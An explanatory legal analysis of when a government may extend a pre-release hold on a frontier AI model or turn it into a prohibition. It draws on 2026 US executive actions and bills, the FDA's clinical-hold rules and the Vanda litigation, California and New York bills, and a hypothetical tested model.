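# Legal standards for extending a pre-release AI hold or converting it into a prohibition

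## Release holds and the legal questions they raise

A release hold is a period during which a developer may not release a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model while the government tests it. Lawmakers have frontier models in mind, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because some of their dangers show up only when someone tests the finished model. Testers may want to know whether it can break into computer networks or coach an untrained person through hazardous laboratory work. Mistakes are harder to correct after release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, with some disruption to its customers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of people have downloaded.

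The hard legal questions arise at the end of a hold. The testers may have found something worrying without establishing how serious it is, or they may need more time. The government can let the hold lapse, in which case the developer may release the model. It can order an extension, which lengthens the hold by a fixed period. Or it can impose a prohibition, which bars release indefinitely or until the developer meets stated conditions.

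The legal difference between an extension and a prohibition is that an extension expires unless the agency renews it, and the developer may then release the model, while a prohibition continues until the developer meets the conditions or persuades someone to lift it. Either can last longer in practice. A 30-day extension that an agency renews five times keeps a model off the market for about half a year, while a prohibition "until the developer repairs the safeguard" might end within a week.

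### Threshold, standard and burdens

People arguing over when a government may extend a hold often conflate four separate issues: the threshold, the standard of proof, the burden of proof and the burden of production.

The threshold is what the evidence must show about a model's risk before the government may act. A statute could set it low, at "a significant risk of serious harm", or high, at "imminent catastrophic risk". Such wording determines how bad the harm must be, how likely, and sometimes how soon.

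A threshold is a claim about the chance that releasing a model leads to serious harm, for example that the chance is greater than 1 in 100. The standard of proof is how confident the decision-maker must be in that claim after seeing the evidence. People confuse the two because both involve probability.

A law can combine a demanding standard of proof with a low risk threshold, or a lax standard with a very high threshold. Suppose engineers survey a cracked bridge and are 90 per cent sure that its chance of collapsing this winter is above 1 in 100. If the law lets a city close any bridge when there is strong proof that the risk is above 1 in 100, the city can close this one, although the bridge will very probably stand. If the law instead lets the city close only a bridge that "will probably collapse", the city can't close this one on the basis of the survey, however certain the engineers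 are about the cracks. Similarly, a politician who promises that no agency will stop a model without "clear and convincing evidence" has not said how dangerous the model has to be.

Courts and agencies use a ladder of standards. The lowest rung that matters here is reasonable grounds: specific facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect the danger, even though the suspicion may well prove wrong. A health inspector who learns that six people fell ill after eating at one restaurant has reasonable grounds to close the kitchen while a laboratory tests the food. The cause might still turn out to be a virus going round the office where all six work. (American usage is loose on this point. Some courts treat "reasonable grounds" as another name for probable cause, the standard for an arrest.)

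The next standard up is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and which applies in most civil suits. If one of the diners sues the restaurant, the judge should find for her even if he thinks there is only a 55 per cent chance that the food made her ill.

Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard. The law assigns it no number, though a probability of 75 per cent gives a rough idea. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state must meet this standard before it can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. The Court reasoned that a mistake about someone's liberty is graver than a mistake about money. Criminal trials use an even higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

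The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. Under the "more likely than not" standard, this matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, but under a higher standard it can decide many more disputes over release holds. Suppose the standard is clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75 per cent, and the decision-maker ends up 60 per cent sure that a model is over the threshold. If the government carries the burden, the developer may release the model. If the developer carries it, the hold continues, because the developer must prove that the model is under the threshold and the decision-maker is only 40 per cent sure of that. On these numbers, the burden decides the outcome whenever the decision-maker's confidence that the model is over the threshold lies between 25 and 75 per cent.

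The burden of production determines which side must supply evidence, and it need not fall on the side that has to persuade. In American job-discrimination suits, for example, once a dismissed worker has made out a basic case, the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason for the dismissal, but the worker must still convince the court that discrimination was the real cause. A hold statute could similarly require the developer to hand over the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests, while leaving the government to prove the danger.

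### The executive order and the June 2026 suspension

The United States has no statutory release hold for AI models. The closest equivalent is a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the review framework. A developer would ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide with the help of classified benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model's skill in biology or chemistry does not affect whether the order covers it.

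For a covered model, the developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The 30-day period therefore comes before a limited release to chosen organisations, which may happen some time before the public can use the model.

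Nothing in this scheme lets the government block a release. Section 3(c) provides that the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The 30 days are a maximum, and there is no mechanism for extending them. The order uses "threshold" to mean the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes covered. Crossing it makes a model eligible for the review but gives no agency a ground for blocking its release. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

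Section 5 of the order also preserves whatever authority the law already grants to an agency. Within ten days, the Department of Commerce had used some of that authority against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The fullest public account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 12 June the department directed Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It acted under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign citizens. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled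 both models worldwide.

The department and Anthropic then negotiated out of public view for eighteen days. On 26 June Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a defined set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted all the controls. Because people were already using the models, this was a suspension of access rather than a release hold. It still worked much like a prohibition while it lasted because, according to the senators, it ended only when the department and the company had negotiated a resolution.

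The reason for it is less clear than the dates. According to the senators, the department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, and a later description attributed the matter to "a narrow jailbreak finding". The Congressional Research Service, writing on 9 July, described the same episode as the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and the developer may be able to repair the flaw it exploits in days, but advanced cyber capability is a property of the model and will remain after the repair. A developer could not have worked out from the two descriptions what would get its next model suspended.

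That is the substance of the senators' complaint that the standards were opaque. They supported intervention in principle, and they conceded that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns". They objected to restrictions that could arrive without notice, on requirements that nobody had published. Their questions to the administration fall largely into the categories set out above:

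- *Threshold.* They wanted to know what makes a security risk sufficient to justify a restriction, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak or a remediable vulnerability from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.
- *Evidence.* They asked whether a company gets notice and a chance to submit technical evidence of its own, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking.
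- *Duration and remedy.* They asked for the criteria for narrowing or lifting a restriction, the timetable for decisions, and the route of appeal.

The standard of proof, meaning how sure officials must be before they act, is not a separate item among the nine requests.

The senators also worried that customers and allies may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether an American model will stay available. Their letter reports that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but that is thin evidence of a lasting shift among customers. The case of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is more telling. The company limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, and the letter mentions no formal order. A developer that has just watched a rival lose its whole user base within hours has reason to agree to a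 delay that no law requires, and such an informal delay has no threshold, standard or deadline that outsiders can check.

### Access without approval

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a statutory alternative, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061). The bill would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 calendar days before putting the model on the market. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This test is much broader than the executive order's cyber test.

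This would be a true release hold, though a short one, because the developer could not lawfully release the model until the 21 days had passed. The hold would then end regardless of what the tests had found. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the developer could ignore it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. It notes that the bill does not require tests to be finished before release, provide for a review that overruns, or include a process for settling disagreements over results.

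Under S.5061, a developer that fails to give access faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that its model is available without the NSA's guidance. Before bringing a case, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model from the market and handing over access. This is the only point at which the bill would take a model away from users, and it would apply even to a harmless model that skipped the review, but not to a dangerous one that went through it. In effect, the bill imposes a duty to produce evidence but doesn't provide for any decision based on that evidence, so it needs no threshold for blocking a release and no standard or burden of proof.

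Warner returned in September with a stronger proposal, the AI Risk Management and Security Act. As Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection is enough to defeat such a request.

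Whether the board could have stopped a release is uncertain. Roll Call describes no approval step and no power to extend the 45 days. Enforceable standards might still have prevented a release if a developer could not lawfully release a model that failed them, but that depends on the remedy for a breach. Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His objection concerns who decides rather than how much evidence the decision should require, although judges are used to asking for a stated standard and a party who must meet it.

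### From September to December 2026

The administration kept to voluntary arrangements through the autumn. On the day of Cruz's objection, the president and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It leaves open the possibility of turning those commitments into law later. In early October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at the head of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). According to Stan, the force has no statutory authority (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The review framework under Executive Order 14409 was due on 1 August, but Gold reported that it was still unreleased on 6 October (*Democrats press White House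 on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

In the newest commitments, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). These auditors may well find a danger, but they have no legal power to hold a model back.

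Congress has been moving toward a power to block unsafe models. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted this power in a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three further proposals: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). All three would let the government stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Congress had enacted none of these by early December.

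The SAFE and MONITOR proposals have different defaults. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE draft would require models to meet government safety standards, but would leave it to the Commerce Secretary to block one that seems unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

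Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That fairly describes June 2026, when one company disabled two models for all its users because of a directive and another limited a release after talks with officials. It cannot describe the executive order, which disclaims any preclearance requirement.

### Model M

A hypothetical case makes the rival rules easier to compare. Suppose Congress has enacted a mandatory 30-day release hold, and a developer has submitted a finished frontier model, Model M. The hold is now on day 27.

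The testers had untrained people attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for hazardous work. With Model M's help, 14 of 30 finished it (47 per cent), compared with 8 of 30 without the model (27 per cent). The testers also tried 200 times to get past the model's safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests, and succeeded 4 times (2 per cent). One test of the model's cyber capabilities is unfinished and has produced no result.

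The hold expires in three days. Before then the government has to let it lapse, extend it or prohibit the release.

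## The clinical hold standard for drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a version of Model M's problem for decades. Before testing an unapproved drug on people, a company or researcher, called the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application, which describes the planned trial and the results of laboratory and animal studies of the drug. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc., et al. v. Food and Drug Administration, et al.*, the federal judge John Bates (2020) explains that the trial may begin after 30 days without FDA approval unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way.

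The 30-day wait before a trial can start corresponds to a release hold. A clinical hold, despite its name, is closer to a prohibition, because it has no expiry date and lasts until the sponsor satisfies the FDA. The rules do not provide for a fixed-term extension of the 30-day wait, so a reviewer who still has concerns on day 30 must either let the trial start or find a legal ground for stopping it.

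### Grounds for a hold

Congress wrote the FDA's power to impose clinical holds into statute in 1997, in section 355(i)(3) of title 21 of the US Code. The FDA may impose a hold at any time if the drug represents "an unreasonable risk to the safety" of the trial's subjects, or for other reasons it has established by regulation. The FDA had published its main reasons in 1987, and Congress left them in force.

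They appear in section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), and they vary with the phase of the trial. A Phase 1 trial is usually a drug's first test in people and typically has 20 to 80 subjects. The FDA may hold one if it finds any of the following:

- The subjects face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The doctors running the trial lack the training and experience for it.
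- The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what they need to know about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks required information that the FDA needs to assess the risks to subjects.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or a fetus.

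The fourth ground lets the FDA impose a hold without finding that a drug is dangerous, if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. Without this ground, a sponsor could make a hold less likely by skipping an experiment that might reveal an unreasonable risk. Federal chemical law has a similar ground for new chemicals that regulators lack the data to judge. The amount of information required depends on the trial. Section 312.23 ties the kind, duration and scope of animal testing to the length and nature of the human study, so a four-week trial needs less animal testing than a year-long one.

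All five grounds also apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether a drug works and may enrol hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA may also hold one of these later trials if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The agency explained in the 1987 preamble to its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that a trial that cannot meet its objectives exposes people to risk for no purpose. It did not extend this ground to Phase 1 because it wanted to remove impediments to innovation, and it accepted that a few badly designed first trials would go ahead as a result.

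The FDA chose the word "clearly" deliberately, writing that it meant to put "a substantial burden" on itself. Before stopping a trial over its design, the agency must prove that the flaw seriously undermines the trial's purpose. The sponsor, however, bears the burden of supplying safety information and loses if it is missing.

### What "unreasonable" and "significant" mean

The statute requires the FDA to consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the design of the trial, the condition under study and the health of the subjects when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. A drug that suppresses the immune system may be a reasonable risk for people whose cancer has resisted every other treatment, but the same dose, with the same side effects, would be an unreasonable risk for healthy volunteers in a hay fever trial.

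A trial's design determines how many people an unexpected reaction can harm. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received a new antibody called TGN1412, one after another on a single morning, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one person.

The statute does not list possible benefit by name, but benefit is considered as part of the patients' condition. It also matters during a hold. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the FDA may in some cases let patients stay on a drug if the potential benefits outweigh the risks of continuing.

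The word "significant" appears in the regulation but not in the statute. Its natural meaning sets a minimum size for the risk. For example, an extra blood sample with no scientific purpose exposes a subject to an unjustified risk of a bruise, but nobody would stop a trial over it. The FDA gives no figure for how large the risk must be. The Supreme Court's best-known reading of "significant risk" comes from workplace safety law and mainly concerns the burden of proof.

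The regulation also does not specify how sure the FDA must be that a trial endangers its subjects before imposing a hold. The FDA may impose one "if it finds that" a ground exists. Other provisions do set a standard of proof. The FDA needs "reasonable evidence" to hold an uncontrolled trial because it is drawing patients away from a better one, and "convincing evidence" that a drug does not work to terminate a later-phase application for that reason.

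### How a hold begins and ends

Before imposing a hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". An official may give the order by telephone. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reasons for the hold, and a full written explanation must follow within 30 days. A partial hold can cap the number of doses or the length of treatment. During a full hold, the trial cannot enroll new subjects, and existing subjects must stop taking the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue.

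In 1987 one sponsor asked the FDA for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other hold. Another wanted holds unrelated to safety to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted every appeal, including a formal hearing. The FDA refused both requests. It argued that the procedure had to be quick and informal because its reviewers had only 30 days to look at a new trial and sponsors could later change a trial substantially without warning.

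To get a hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response to the problems listed in the order. The FDA must answer in writing within 30 days and give reasons. If the agency misses this deadline, the hold continues, because a trial may resume only after the FDA says so. By contrast, a new trial may begin if the FDA delays. The sponsor can ask the agency to reconsider at any point.

If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status under section 312.45, which the agency described as a way to "clear the books". It must first notify the sponsor, who can argue that a continuing dispute is a reason to keep the application active. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may propose termination. An application can thus go from hold to termination without anyone learning more about the drug, although the sponsor may object along the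 way and file a new application afterwards.

Termination under section 312.44 ends all trials under the application, and the sponsor must recall or dispose of the unused drug. The FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold first. The table compares the safety wording for a Phase 1 trial at each level.

| Order | What the FDA must find | What comes before the order |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | "Unreasonable and significant risk", or too little information to assess the risk | Discussion with the sponsor, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk" |
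| Ordinary termination | The same risk, or too little information to assess safety | A written proposal and a chance to respond, with a hearing available if the FDA rejects the response |
| Immediate termination | "An immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals" | No hearing; the sponsor can seek one afterwards |

The threshold for ending a Phase 1 programme is therefore almost the same as the threshold for pausing it. For ordinary termination, the FDA must follow more procedure but need not show a greater danger. The threshold is higher only for immediate termination, which skips that procedure. The FDA's draft test for immediate termination referred to "a significant danger to the public health", but the agency changed this after a comment asked for a test centred on individuals.

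### How often the FDA imposes holds

The FDA lets most new applications proceed without a hold. In fiscal year 2013 its drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and placed 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the first 30 days. Problems with the drug's chemistry and manufacturing were the most common reason, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicology. Commercial sponsors fared about the same as academic ones. The rate was similar for cancer drugs. Of 956 products whose applications arrived from 2014 to 2017, the FDA placed 75, or 7.8 per cent, on hold. Two thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun.

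The number of holds has grown since then. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022, 121 of them partial, up from 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012. Part of the growth comes from a larger number of trials. Across the agency, holds rose by 66 per cent from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose by 43 per cent, so the number of holds per application rose by about 16 per cent.

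More than half of the applications held in 2013 became active within a year. That is a tolerable record for drugs, which take many years to develop, but a year is a very long time for a frontier model. Competitors would probably overtake a developer that waited that long, so a temporary order would harm the developer about as much as a permanent one.

None of these figures shows how many holds were necessary, because when the FDA stops a trial, nobody finds out whether the drug would have hurt the subjects. But the agency has many comparable cases to learn from. Its drug centre received 1,960 applications in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. A reviewer of frontier models would see a tiny fraction of that.

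### Vanda v. FDA

The fullest judicial test of the missing-information ground concerned tradipitant, a drug that Vanda Pharmaceuticals was developing for gastroparesis. Gastroparesis is a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and pain but is not fatal. In 2016 Vanda proposed a four-week trial, supported by toxicity studies lasting six months in rats and three months in dogs, and the FDA allowed it to proceed.

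In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend treatment by 12 months. The FDA replied that it first needed a nine-month toxicity study in an animal other than a rodent, which in practice meant dogs. Vanda cut its request to eight extra weeks, for a total of about three months, and the FDA accepted. Vanda then proposed the 12-month extension twice more. On 19 December 2018, after an internal policy council had backed the reviewers, the FDA imposed a partial hold on human trials longer than three months. It cited "insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects".

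Vanda sued the FDA in February 2019. Its complaint argued that the agency had never made an "Unreasonable Risk Determination" about tradipitant, had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold, and had treated a guidance document as law (Vanda, 2019). The guidance, which grew out of work by an international panel of scientists, recommends nine-month studies in non-rodents before long human trials and expressly states that it is not binding.

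The FDA soon conceded that its explanation might have gaps and asked the court to send the decision back so that it could fill them. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), the court agreed but left the hold in force in the meantime. It reasoned that a trial's risks to patients could be "unpredictable and irreversible", and that Vanda would get its reconsideration sooner if the decision went back to the agency than if the company litigated to the end.

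In its new explanation, the FDA said that the three-month dog studies already showed worrying signs of toxicity and that it wanted to know whether these would get worse with longer exposure. It also defended nine months of animal testing as the scientific minimum for long trials in general, citing studies in which longer animal tests had revealed harms that shorter ones had missed. Two strains of rat had reacted differently to tradipitant, which was a further reason to test another species.

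Bates ruled for the FDA in January 2020. He found that the agency had not treated the guidance as binding, because it had justified requiring the nine-month study with the scientific literature and the facts about tradipitant. The regulation required "adequate information", a phrase broad enough to let the FDA decide what was adequate in a particular case. He also rejected the argument that the FDA had not shown that dog studies predict harm in people. Because Congress had built animal testing into the law, he reasoned, the law presupposes that the results have some relevance to humans.

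Vanda objected that the FDA had unfairly added new studies supporting its position without considering new evidence against it. Bates replied that a sponsor's application must stand on its own merits, and that the statute lets the FDA impose a hold without first hearing contrary argument. Vanda could have submitted its evidence with a request to lift the hold, which would have entitled it to an answer within 30 days, but the company had thought this "redundant and pointless". Bates also found it irrelevant that an FDA official had read one of the tradipitant studies more favourably in 2005, because disagreement among staff does not undo an agency's final decision.

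The ruling shows that a court may demand little of an agency that imposes a hold because it lacks information. The FDA had to show a rational connection between the evidence and its demand for a further study, but not that taking tradipitant for a year would probably harm anyone. Bates said that judges should defer most to agencies on scientific questions. In *Paw Shucks*, the drug lawyer Sara Koblitz (2020) called the outcome "essentially guaranteed" and wondered what Vanda had hoped to gain.

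Still, one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The FDA could also point to the findings in dogs, so its case did not rest only on missing evidence. A judge might be less patient with an agency that had found nothing suspicious and just wanted another test.

Vanda's case shows that a "temporary" order can last a long time. Vanda did not appeal, and it refused on ethical grounds to run a study that would require killing the dogs. When it later asked for fast-track status, which speeds up a drug's development and review, the FDA denied the request, partly because the hold prevented Vanda from gathering long-term data. The appeals court upheld the denial in *An opinion was released in case 23-5200, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA* (2024), written by Judge Harry Edwards.

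The FDA lifted a partial hold on testing the same drug for motion sickness. The hold had capped one study at 90 doses until Vanda ran a further dog study. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* reported that the agency dropped the cap after accepting that people would take the drug only for occasional journeys, which made the longer animal data unnecessary. The FDA approved tradipitant for motion sickness in December 2025.

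Vanda filed a new suit over the gastroparesis study in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026). In its report to investors that summer, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) said that a partial hold still blocked a 52-week safety study, in part because the company had not run the nine-month animal study. Vanda argues that a more recent law allows alternatives to animal tests and that the hold exceeds the FDA's authority. The court may examine that argument more closely than the one in 2020, because the Supreme Court has since told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The suit was still pending at the time of the investor report, more than seven years after the first order.

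### From trial subjects to the public

The missing-information ground for a drug hold concerns gaps in what the sponsor has submitted. Vanda, for example, had declined to run the study that the FDA wanted. This ground looks like the easiest part of the drug standard to carry over to AI, since Model M's cyber test is unfinished and the government can't yet assess that risk. But Model M's developer may have submitted everything it was asked for, and the testers may simply be late. If a statute let the government hold a model whenever information was lacking, the testers could prolong the hold by working slowly, so Congress would need to specify whose delay can justify a hold.

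A hold statute would also need to specify which tests a developer must pass or complete. Vanda could at least read in a published document that a year-long trial normally calls for nine months of animal data. Frontier developers have no comparable list. The link between tests and harm is also less settled for AI than for drugs. Bates could rely on a statute that already treated animal studies as relevant to people. If a hold statute doesn't specify which tests are relevant, Model M's developer can argue that success at a harmless laboratory task reveals little about hazardous work, and the agency will have to defend the test's relevance on the science alone.

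The "unreasonable risk" standard is harder to apply to AI models. A trial subject has normally read a consent form, is one of a few dozen or a few thousand people, and may benefit from the drug. If a criminal uses Model M to lock a hospital's records, the patients whose operations are canceled never agreed to any risk from Model M and may never have used it. The drug statute's criteria include the subjects' health and the condition under study, which have no obvious counterpart for these patients.

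Drug law is stricter when subjects cannot consent. Some emergency treatments can be tested only on people who are unconscious or otherwise unable to agree, and the FDA may hold such a trial if the sponsor fails to meet extra conditions. One condition is that the trial must offer its subjects a prospect of direct benefit. An AI model that endangers strangers for other people's convenience would have difficulty meeting that condition.

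However, a hold on a finished model can keep a working product from millions of people, including security engineers who would use it to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. By comparison, a hold on an early drug trial keeps an unproven drug from a small group, although it may also delay a useful medicine for many more. A decision about whether Model M's risk is reasonable should count the losses from withholding it. The "unreasonable" risk standard allows this, but decades of FDA decisions about medical harms such as tumours and nausea offer no guidance on how much weight to give those losses.

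The closest AI counterpart to a drug trial is probably a limited release, in which selected organisations agree to use a new model while the developer watches for problems and can cut off access. A general release is more like putting a drug on sale, which the sponsor can do only after showing that the drug is safe and effective. Applying the clinical hold standard to a general release therefore subjects the developer to a less demanding test than a sponsor must meet before selling a drug.

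The partial hold is worth adopting in any case. The FDA let patients take tradipitant for three months but blocked a longer trial until it had better data. The government could likewise let Model M's developer serve vetted customers from its own computers while barring release of the weights until the cyber test is complete. Some people would then benefit from the model, and the developer could still withdraw it if the test went badly.

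### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

Two state legislatures have passed bills that used "unreasonable risk" as a standard for restricting the release of AI models. California's SB 1047, passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harms of comparable gravity.

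New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and counted only harm caused in certain ways, such as through a chemical or biological weapon.

The phrase is almost the same as the FDA's, but it worked differently in these bills. The FDA can stop a trial over the risk of injury to a single subject, whereas both states' bills covered only disasters. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 might be reasonable for a seriously ill patient and unreasonable if the outcome is 100 deaths. The bills therefore set a high threshold for the severity of the harm and possibly a very low one for its probability, though neither gave a figure for the probability.

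The bills also would have left the developer to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong. Neither bill created a release hold or required an agency to clear a model. Both required written safety protocols, but neither made an inconclusive test a separate ground for blocking a release. Under either bill, Model M's developer would have had to decide whether it could defend a release in court with the cyber test unfinished.

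Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. California enacted a different law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not generally ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on deployment, so no court has had to decide how much risk from an AI model is unreasonable under either bill.

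## The case for holding a model until test findings are resolved

The strictest response to an inconclusive review is to keep the model off the market until its developer has resolved the test findings. Supporters of this rule accept that an unresolved finding doesn't prove a model dangerous, but they argue that the developer should have to find out whether it is, and delay release in the meantime.

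The developer can investigate a test finding with less time and effort than anyone else, because it chose the training data, tested earlier versions for months and employs the engineers who know the model best. If outside testers report that Model M helped untrained people through a laboratory task, the developer can search the training data for the source of that skill, or strengthen a safeguard and run the trial again. A government team that first saw the model four weeks ago would need far longer to do either. The developer also earns the revenue from a release, while most victims of a disaster would be people with no stake in the company. Lawsuits can only partly correct this imbalance, because a bankrupt developer cannot compensate everyone.

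Keeping the hold in place until the developer answers also gives it a reason to answer fast. If the hold lapsed on day 30 regardless, a developer with an awkward finding would do best to answer slowly. The FDA's power to stop a drug trial for insufficient information creates the same incentive, but this rule would go further by also keeping a model off the market over a worrying result that falls short of showing an unreasonable risk.

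None of the proposals below would hold a model for every unresolved finding. They differ on which findings justify a hold, how long a review can last, and whether some people can use the model during the review.

### Developer testing and federal review under S.5616

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), a U.S. Senate bill, was an early and detailed attempt to write such a rule for AI. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it with four other senators on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber work.

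A new AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would first design a standard evaluation and rubrics for scoring it. The evaluation would measure whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline, which the bill defined as what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results to the office with a written notice.

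The under secretary who heads the office could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. She would score the results against the rubrics and decide whether the developer had sufficiently mitigated the risks. She could demand any further material she thought necessary. If she determined that the model "poses insufficiently mitigated" risks of these five kinds to national security, she could prohibit its deployment, as long as she told the developer within five days of finishing the review. She would also have to give the developer an explanation.

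The developer could then submit new material and ask for a second review, which the office would have to complete within another 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that used both routes in turn might wait nine months for a final answer. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would risk up to ten years in prison, and civil fines could reach $1 million a day.

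The bill did not specify a probability of harm. If a model raised the chance of a successful attack from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, that would be an increase over the baseline, but whether it mattered would depend on the rubrics. The phrase "insufficiently mitigated" concerns what the developer has done about a risk, so two models with the same knowledge of pathogens could be treated differently because one has better safeguards. This fits the argument from the developer's position, since safeguards are what a developer can most readily fix. But the under secretary would still have to reach a determination before prohibiting anything, and the bill did not state how sure she must be.

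S.5616 had gaps as a release hold. It expressly barred deployment only of a model that the office had already prohibited, so a developer could arguably have filed its notice and released the model the next day. The Secretary might have closed this gap with a power to set timelines by regulation. The bill also made no provision for a review that ran past 90 days. The only order it authorized was a prohibition on deployment, and it included no express power to allow release to some customers under conditions.

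### Vetting proposals in 2026

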